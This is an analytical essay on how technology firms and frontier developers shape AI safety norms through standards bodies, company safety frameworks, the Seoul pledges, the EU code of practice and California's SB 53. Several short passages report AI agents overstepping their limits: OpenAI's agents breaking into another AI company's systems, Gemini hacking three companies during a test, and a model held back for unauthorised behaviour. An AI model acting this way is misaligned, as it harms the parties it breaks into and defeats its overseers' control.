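# How transnational firms shape AI safety norms through international standards bodies

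## The firms, the standards bodies and why voluntary standards bind

A technical standard is a written set of rules or guidelines that many organisations can apply in the same way, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the steps for protecting customer data. Most standards are voluntary. Committees of experts write them, often on their employers' time, and in artificial intelligence (AI) those employers include firms that sell the systems the standards cover. An international committee has worked on AI standards since 2018. Over the same years, governments, industry groups and individual companies have issued their own guidance on how to test an AI model and when to release it. Safety norms are shared expectations about what a responsible developer must do in these matters, and companies are involved in most of the places where these norms are written down.

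The companies fall into two groups. The older group is technology multinationals such as Microsoft, IBM, Google, Amazon and the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei. These firms are transnational, meaning they have operations and interests in several countries and can act inside several national systems at once. They also employ dedicated standards staff. The newer group is frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Google belongs to both because its subsidiary Google DeepMind trains frontier models.

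For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Several described certain established technology companies as very influential in drafting standards. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other AI companies were largely absent because they had no tradition of taking part. The interviewees were chosen for the variety of their views, and their accounts are hard to check because many standards bodies do not publish who proposed or drafted a given text.

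### What counts as a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard narrowly in their joint Guide 2, as a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, and aims at the best achievable order in its field. Documents of this kind are formal standards, and an organisation with set procedures for producing them is a standards body.

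Political scientists often define standards more broadly. In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) treat standards as instruments of governance. Their 2011 definition, quoted by Roberts and Ziosi, includes any rules by which expert bodies prescribe, in law or in fact, the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. This covers the specifications and guidance written by consortia, which are bodies that companies set up for this purpose outside the formal standards bodies.

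Which firms look powerful depends largely on the definition of a standard. If only formal standards count, influence seems to lie with the multinationals that have standards departments and sit on the committees, where OpenAI is almost absent. Frontier developers look more central once the definition includes the guidance and benchmarks of consortia. Roberts and Ziosi choose the narrow definition because the wide one covers too many kinds of document for a focused study. That is reasonable for a study of committees, but it would be a poor choice for a study of safety norms because, as their own interviews suggest, consortia and government institutes now produce documents that often serve the same purpose as formal standards. Another important kind of document is a developer's safety framework, the published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release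 decisions. It fits neither definition well because a single company writes it to govern its own conduct.

### The bodies

ISO and the IEC are non-governmental organisations based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, while ISO covers most other sectors and has more than 25,000 standards. They work together on information technology, including AI.

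The joint subcommittee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). It first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), which counted more than 800 experts and 32 published documents. By July 2026 it had published 44 documents and had 48 more in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal. The main titles listed there cover terminology, data quality, robustness, bias and similar topics. None mentions tests for dangerous capabilities or the decision to release a model, which are the core of a frontier developer's safety framework. The closest are drafts on testing AI and on risks in generative AI.

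The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, with 194 member states. The ITU, ISO and the IEC make up the "Big Three", the principal standards bodies that the World Trade Organization (WTO) formally recognises. The ITU's AI standards mostly cover the use of AI in telecommunications networks.

Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which handles electrotechnical standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU AI Act. By Portail Qualité's count, the committee had 18 published documents and 35 in development in July 2026. It can also adopt texts directly from ISO and the IEC.

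The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also runs a standards programme. It has published a standard on handling algorithmic bias (IEEE 7003-2024) and is drafting another, P3419, on evaluating large language models.

Three consortia come up most often. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on frontier safety. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, produces performance and safety benchmarks. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with civil-society groups and academics. ISO lists MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, but not the Frontier Model Forum, among the organisations in liaison with SC 42. Liaison status lets an outside body contribute without a vote.

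Governments have set up AI safety institutes (Britain's is now called a "security" institute), whose technical staff test advanced models and publish guidance and evaluation methods. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had weak ties to the formal standards bodies. International AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, produce declarations and pledges. At Seoul, 16 companies committed to publish safety frameworks.

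### Standards that connect products and standards that limit harm

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international governance, offered an explanation for why firms want standards, and much later work relies on it. Their paper *International "Standards" and International Governance* uses game theory to distinguish two situations. In a coordination problem, each firm gains by doing what the others do. In a prisoners' dilemma, each gains by leaving a costly duty to the others.

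Suppose two firms each choose format A or B, and each earns 3 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Once both use A, neither gains by switching alone, so the standard needs no enforcement. The firms may still fight over which format to adopt, since one of them may own the patents.

Suppose two firms each decide whether to run a safety test. Each test costs the firm that runs it 3 and brings a benefit of 2 to both firms, because accidents become rarer and customers trust the industry more. If both test, each ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each has 0. If only one tests, it ends up with −1 and its rival gets 2. Whatever the rival does, a firm ends up 1 better off by skipping the test, so both skip, although both would be better off if both tested. If skipping led to a fine or a lost contract worth more than 1, each firm would do better to test. These figures leave out the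 harm an untested model might do to people outside the two firms. Counting that harm strengthens the case for testing but does not change the firms' incentives.

Abbott and Snidal cross this distinction with another, between effects that come from technology or physical activity and effects that come from public policy. Roberts and Ziosi apply the resulting four categories to AI:

- Technological interconnectivity: products have to work together, as railway track must share a gauge. AI has a few such standards, for cloud interoperability and for AI in networks.
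- Transactional interconnectivity: organisations can deal with one another more easily, for instance through standard licences for sharing models and datasets.
- Physical externalities: one actor's conduct harms another, as pollution does. Standards on information security and on the functional safety of AI belong here.
- Policy externalities: one jurisdiction's laws affect actors in another, and a common standard reduces the friction.

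Most of the effort in AI has gone into the last two categories. Roberts and Ziosi infer that companies such as OpenAI have little reason to learn how standards committees work, because their models run well without the standards. They contrast this with the internet, where engineers built shared protocols because networks could not function without them. Support went to newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, and as a result ISO's own attempt to develop internet standards had little success. Something similar has happened in AI since models began to use external tools. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a format for connecting models to tools, in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months although no law required it.

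The theory has limits, because firms may have their own reasons to want a harm-limiting standard. A company that sells in forty countries may want one because following one set of rules costs less than following forty, and a firm that already runs expensive tests may want its rivals to be required to run them too. These motives give firms a reason to help draft a standard. It is less clear that they give firms a reason to support a demanding one, which is the kind that requires outside pressure in the prisoners' dilemma.

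### How a voluntary document acquires force

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, but not for how well its products must perform. A company that adopts it must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. No company has to use it, but a standard of this kind can become binding in practice in four ways.

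Voluntary standards bind most directly when the law refers to them. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that turn the Act's general requirements for high-risk systems into workable detail. Its request covers ten areas (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*). JTC 21 drafts the standards, and CEN and CENELEC publish them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each one against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system built to the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may take another route, but must then make its own case that it complies. Most providers will prefer the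 presumption, especially because many high-risk systems need only self-certification and the standard gives the provider something definite to check against.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not confer this presumption. After a dispute over whether it could meet the quality-management requirement in Article 17 of the Act, JTC 21 wrote a separate text, EN 18286, for that purpose. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. That was premature in the legal sense, because the presumption arises only when a standard is cited in the Official Journal. The other standards for the Act are late. Their original deadline was April 2025, and a Council of the EU timeline shows that a second request moved it to August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work, but the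 texts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still drafts in July 2026. The EU has meanwhile postponed the main high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. The strongest of the four mechanisms has therefore worked for AI so far mostly through the expectation that it will apply.

Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to governments. When a member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is about to be completed, the member "shall use" the standard as a basis for the regulation. Roberts and Ziosi describe countries as "encouraged" to do so, which understates the wording. But the exception is wide. A government may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, and the agreement's open-ended list of such objectives includes national security and the protection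 of human health or safety. Governments use this exception, and their rules diverge in practice.

Applied to ISO/IEC 42001, the article would require a country planning its own rules on AI management to start from the SC 42 text or be ready to justify departing from it. Whether the article applies is uncertain, because the agreement covers products and much AI reaches customers as an online service. A standard about how a company organises itself may also not be "relevant" to a rule about what a product must do. Still, the article helps to explain why a firm might care about a committee whose output it could ignore at home. Every WTO member may have to take account of a clause agreed in SC 42 when it writes regulations, while a Frontier Model Forum report has no comparable standing.

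Certification works through the market. Private certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, audit companies. A national accreditation body vouches for the certifier, and another SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. Anda Bologa reports for CEPA, a policy institute, that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. OpenAI went through an audit even though, according to the interviewees, it had shown little interest in writing this type of standard.

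The certificate confirms only that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. Bologa points out that it cannot guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Claude. It may also cover only some of a company's services. The certification that AWS announced in November 2024 covered four named services, and a follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. In April 2026, BSI (2026), a British certifier that would benefit from advertising demand, wrote that only a small number of organisations held a certificate.

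The last mechanism is the purchasing contract. A customer can make certification a condition of sale, and once the seller signs, the voluntary standard becomes an obligation that a court can enforce. In some industries, a few dominant buyers have used such contracts to change conduct throughout their supply chains. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will happen in AI, because a few firms supply general-purpose models to customers in every sector and no single buyer has comparable influence. Direct evidence is limited. Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained* describes corporate buyers adding questions about AI governance to their tenders, but Snowflake is a software vendor with an interest in the subject, and no public dataset records who has adopted which standard. Where buyers do require certification, small vendors bear a heavier burden than large firms. Bologa expects companies to seek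 both ISO/IEC 42001 certification and conformity with the European standard, and small vendors may struggle to afford both.

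## What an AI safety norm is

In international relations, *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein, 1996) defines norms as collective expectations about the proper behaviour of actors with a given identity, and *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) uses almost the same definition. In AI safety, the relevant identity is "responsible frontier developer". An expectation counts as a norm only if people other than the developer, such as rivals, researchers, customers and officials, hold it and think the developer ought to meet it. A breach then brings criticism or a demand for an explanation.

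A norm differs from a habit in that companies are expected to follow it. Developers often sell a model in several sizes, for example, and although a company that stopped would inconvenience some customers, nobody would call it irresponsible.

A public commitment binds only the company that makes it. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. No other developer would have been at fault if Anthropic had failed, but it met the goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

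A formal standard gets its status from the procedure that produced it, so ISO/IEC 42001 would still be a standard if no company followed it. A law, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, differs because a state can enforce it whether or not anyone thinks it is right. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice, and left the practices that go beyond legal requirements in its own safety framework (OpenAI, 2026).

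Testing a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release is a norm because people expect it of any company at the frontier, including one that never promised it. The same conduct can also be a commitment and a legal duty, and it can start as one of these and become another. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The wait is currently one company's plan, but it would become a norm if people began to blame other developers for not waiting, whether or not the legislation passed.

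### Where the frameworks came from

Most of the norms discussed here were first written down in companies' safety frameworks, but the companies did not invent the idea of a framework alone. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was called ARC Evals until late 2023. It says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first such policy followed that September. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared in December, and Google DeepMind became the third developer with a framework in May 2024. METR later counted twelve developers with frameworks.

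Anthropic also claims some of the credit. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it said it had hoped its policy would lead other companies to write similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the policy's successes. The order of events fits both METR's account and Anthropic's, and both organisations have an interest in being seen as the originator. In its current framework, Google points to a wider group, citing a British government paper on frontier safety processes, METR's work, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the reports of the Frontier Model Forum. So an outside evaluator supplied at least part of the concept and a government contributed early, but the companies wrote the texts and kept the power to change them.

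### Six norms in three frameworks

Six expectations recur in these documents: developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance, tie safeguards to those thresholds, limit or stage release, publish the framework and the results, and give access to outside evaluators. The three versions compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025). According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

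Google is the most explicit about testing. It assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release, although it may exempt a small release to trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if gains in the model's capabilities undermine the earlier case for its safety. OpenAI also requires evaluations before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Its reports also cover some models that it uses only internally.

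All three companies publish thresholds. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. For cybersecurity, a model reaches its "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google sets critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. For some of these risks, it also sets lower levels that trigger lighter measures. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one for automated research.

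The research threshold shows how hard it is to define a threshold in advance. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. After the second revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them. Both revisions may have been improvements, but outsiders would expect a fixed threshold to stay the same as the company's models get closer to it.

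Google recommends a degree of security against model theft for each critical level, based on a scale from the research institute RAND. It leaves many specific measures open until a model reaches the level. Anthropic lists measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as filters that block help with chemical or biological weapons. A separate list contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI applied its own rule in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that this required stronger safeguards. A 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework was a weak commitment because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

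Google allows external deployment only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI says it will delay a model or add safeguards if the risk is too high. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and external release. Anthropic now accepts a duty to delay only in limited circumstances.

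All three companies also make some allowance for what their rivals do. Google may judge a release less risky if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which serves a similar purpose. These allowances make some sense because withholding a capability that anyone can already get elsewhere may prevent little harm, but they also let the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

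The companies differ more over publication. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, discloses where they are, and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. Google publishes its framework, but the disclosure section mainly concerns governments, which Google aims to inform if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced clearer guidance on what the company discloses.

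The expectation that developers admit outside evaluators is the least settled of the six. Google may involve outsiders "where appropriate", and a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's reliance on internal judgment. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before deployment, but that promise covered only one model. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request one. Amodei has since written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Testing before release is arguably an established norm among these three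 firms, but each firm still mostly permits outside evaluation on its own terms.

### Rules kept cheaply and rules broken with an excuse

The fact that a developer tests its models does not show that a norm exists, because a company with no sense of obligation would also test if testing cost little. To tell whether there is a norm, we also need to know how others would react if the developer stopped. In the two-firm example above, skipping a test left a firm 1 better off. If skipping also brought criticism that cost the firm 2 in lost recruits and customers, the firm would do better to test. But if the cost of the test rose from 3 to 5, skipping would leave the firm 3 better off before the criticism and still 1 better off after it. If people still expected firms to test, the norm would still exist, but it would be too weak to change what the firm did.

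Amodei believes this kind of pressure is strong. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make the norm effective even if the rival companies cared only about hiring.

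There is little evidence of what compliance costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The article covers the changes OpenAI made after its agents broke into another AI company's systems. That overhead is a substantial cost, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to want control of its agents.

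Another test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays". The delay may have cost the company revenue, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that its shares jumped on the news. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if its shareholders objected.

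A breach can be better evidence of a norm than compliance if the offender feels a need to explain it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which showed that it recognised an emerging norm against land mines when it explained why it felt compelled to keep using them in South Korea.

Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale in October 2024, when it listed the ways in which it had fallen short of its own policy. The list remains on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) maintains:

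- It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had changed some of the tasks used to test autonomy without updating the policy, which the wording arguably required.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Tests in one area had not been designed to establish the promised sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous one.

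The company said each lapse posed minimal risk and explained why. It also changed the rules, extending the three-month interval to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a looser requirement.

This is better read as evidence that Anthropic thought it owed the public an account of any departure from its published framework. That expectation is more general, and probably more important, than a norm that developers test every three months, which was a detail of one company's policy. An offender's silence is harder to interpret, since the company may see no duty to disclose or may know that people will blame it. For example, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

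### The pause pledge and the model that OpenAI held back

A company can also avoid a breach by rewriting the rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy as requiring it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The rule was never quite absolute. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level until the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause.

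Anthropic still has a narrower duty to delay, which applies only to models past the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It has no duty to delay if even one close competitor is careless, which is when keeping the old pledge would have put it at the greatest disadvantage. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not require it to do so.

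Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The paused developer is in the same position as the firm that tests alone in the two-firm example and ends up with −1. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited the lack of agreement on US federal regulation. A board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought the specific commitments had been a mistake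 from the start and that aspirational goals would work better.

Thezvi objects that people had relied on the old promises. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke them, but argues that it has made future trust harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He also reports that some observers now consider any developer's safety commitment worthless. The objection is strongest against Anthropic's own reasoning that safety is a collective action problem. If that is right, developers need promises that rivals can believe, and a promise that a developer will drop once rivals press ahead does little to reassure them.

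The timing makes the case harder to judge. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so strictly speaking it rewrote the rule before the rule became a burden. But two weeks earlier, the company had reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold, which would have brought further obligations under the old policy.

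OpenAI had already made a similar change. Until April 2025, it said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). After these revisions, none of the three companies accepts an unconditional duty to stop, though many of their critics think they should. By Katzenstein's definition, then, developers do not share a norm of stopping regardless of what their rivals do. They still share the expectation that a dangerous model needs safeguards, which Anthropic kept in its recommendations for the industry.

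A company may hold a model back even when its written rules allow its release. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reported that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This reason concerned how the model behaved, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold. The decision is limited evidence that OpenAI's staff and managers recognised some expectation not to release a model they could not adequately control. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the summer's break-ins and had commercial reasons not to sell a product that exceeded its instructions.

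Anthropic's delay in November, nine months after it dropped the pledge, is similar. Entrepreneur reported that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, which is roughly the situation the old pledge was meant for. Amodei presented the company's steps as voluntary. If Anthropic had released the models, critics could have called the decision reckless, but it would have been harder to show that the company had broken its own rule.

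## How safety norms spread from company policies to international pledges and laws

In September 2023, Anthropic was the only frontier developer with a published framework for what it would do if its models became too dangerous. By the end of 2026, versions of that framework's central rule had appeared in a pledge by sixteen companies, an EU code of practice and a California law, and Australia planned to legislate on the same subject. Scholars of international relations call this spread of a norm from some actors to others "norm diffusion". The adopters changed the rule, and the later versions are weaker on whether a company must ever stop.

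### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. A norm first emerges when people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade others that some conduct is required, usually from inside an organisation that gives them a platform. It then cascades, as states adopt it largely because other states have and because they want to count as members in good standing. Finally, people internalise the norm, follow it out of habit, and learn it through law and professional training with little debate.

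A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade, and many norms never reach it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before a third of all states have adopted it. They add that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them; for example, a ban on land mines needs the countries that make and use them.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to show why such cascades are hard to predict. Suppose one of ten developers adopts a rule unprompted, another adopts it once one company has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up adopting the rule. If the second developer instead waits for two others, the process stops at one adopter, even though only that developer's willingness has changed. The number of adopters is therefore a poor guide to how strongly companies believe in a rule.

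*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion. Coercion occurs when a powerful actor attaches penalties or rewards to adopting a rule, as the EU does when it makes access to its market depend on one. Under competition, a government or company adopts a rule because it would otherwise lose investment or customers to rivals. Learning means that evidence has changed the adopter's mind about what works. Emulation means copying a rule without such evidence because respected peers have it. Learning and emulation can produce identical texts, so the best sign of learning is that the adopter studied how the rule had performed elsewhere, though AI risk thresholds have had very little track record to study.

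Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) argues that local actors can reshape a foreign norm rather than simply accept or reject it, a process he calls localisation. Southeast Asian governments, for example, adopted the idea of common security after adapting it to their habit of informal consultation, but resisted proposals that would have let them intervene in one another's affairs. On this view, the changes an adopter makes are evidence of what it wanted from the norm.

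### The Seoul commitments

This section traces a developer's duty to set risk thresholds in advance and to say what will happen when a model crosses them. The first company frameworks set strict consequences. Anthropic promised to pause training, and OpenAI barred the release of any model above "medium" risk.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company that signed agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and set out the process it would follow if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

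The sixteen original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, which later became China's best-known developer, did not sign. The commitments extended the duty to stop to companies that had never published a framework. Under the commitments, home governments should also have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate". But the commitments set no common level of risk, and each company still judged its own models.

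The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then, the host government had lost interest in the subject. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes presentations on company frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in the weeks around the deadline, which suggests that the pledge changed what some companies did even though the host was no longer pressing them. Not every company complied, since METR later counted twelve developers with frameworks, fewer than even the sixteen that first made the pledge.

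### How the EU Code was drafted

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes as voluntary guidance on how providers can meet their obligations. A company that declines the code must still comply with the Act.

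The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, who wrote the drafts and took comments on each. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest, and the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the Act.

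The most detailed criticism is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published with LobbyControl before the Code was finished. It draws on interviews with participants and on lobbying papers. According to the report, model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs that excluded the other 350 or so organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees.

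Other participants had to submit questions through an online platform and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Sources said they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible. The group also found that the consultants supporting the AI Office had commercial ties to model providers. A professor of public management it consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

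The strongest evidence that lobbying worked concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft listed it as optional. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, but it does not prove that they caused the change. The group itself reports that the US government was also pressing the Commission and that the Commission had its own deregulatory programme. Google, by contrast, complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the developers.

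The AI Office and the Commission had not replied by the time the investigation appeared. The Commission had earlier explained, in its public Q&A on the process, that providers would have separate workshops because they were the Code's main addressees, and that all participants would see the minutes. The Act partly supports this defence because it names providers as the parties the AI Office may invite and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. But a legal reason for holding the workshops does not explain why the minutes did not arrive, and without them outsiders cannot check what providers asked for.

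The thresholds remained despite all this. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* had praised the first drafts for their approach to frontier risk, and the final safety chapter kept both parts of the duty. Signatories must define risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, and they may proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a wider list that includes fundamental rights, but discrimination did not return to the group they must assess.

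The Code also added a regulator, the AI Office, to which signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless an exception applies, but each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Code demands far more than the Act on malicious misuse, though they warn that the discretion left to providers could weaken its constraints.

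Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on copyright and transparency. This fits what a non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory, that companies resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation but fought much harder over copyright.

### California's law

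California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then commissioned an expert report that informed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which he signed a year later.

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also report serious incidents to the state. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

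The law requires a developer to follow its published framework, but it does not set the thresholds or require the developer to stop when a model crosses one. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company can break the law by ignoring its own strict rule, and can avoid that risk by writing a looser one. This gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legal document, as OpenAI has done.

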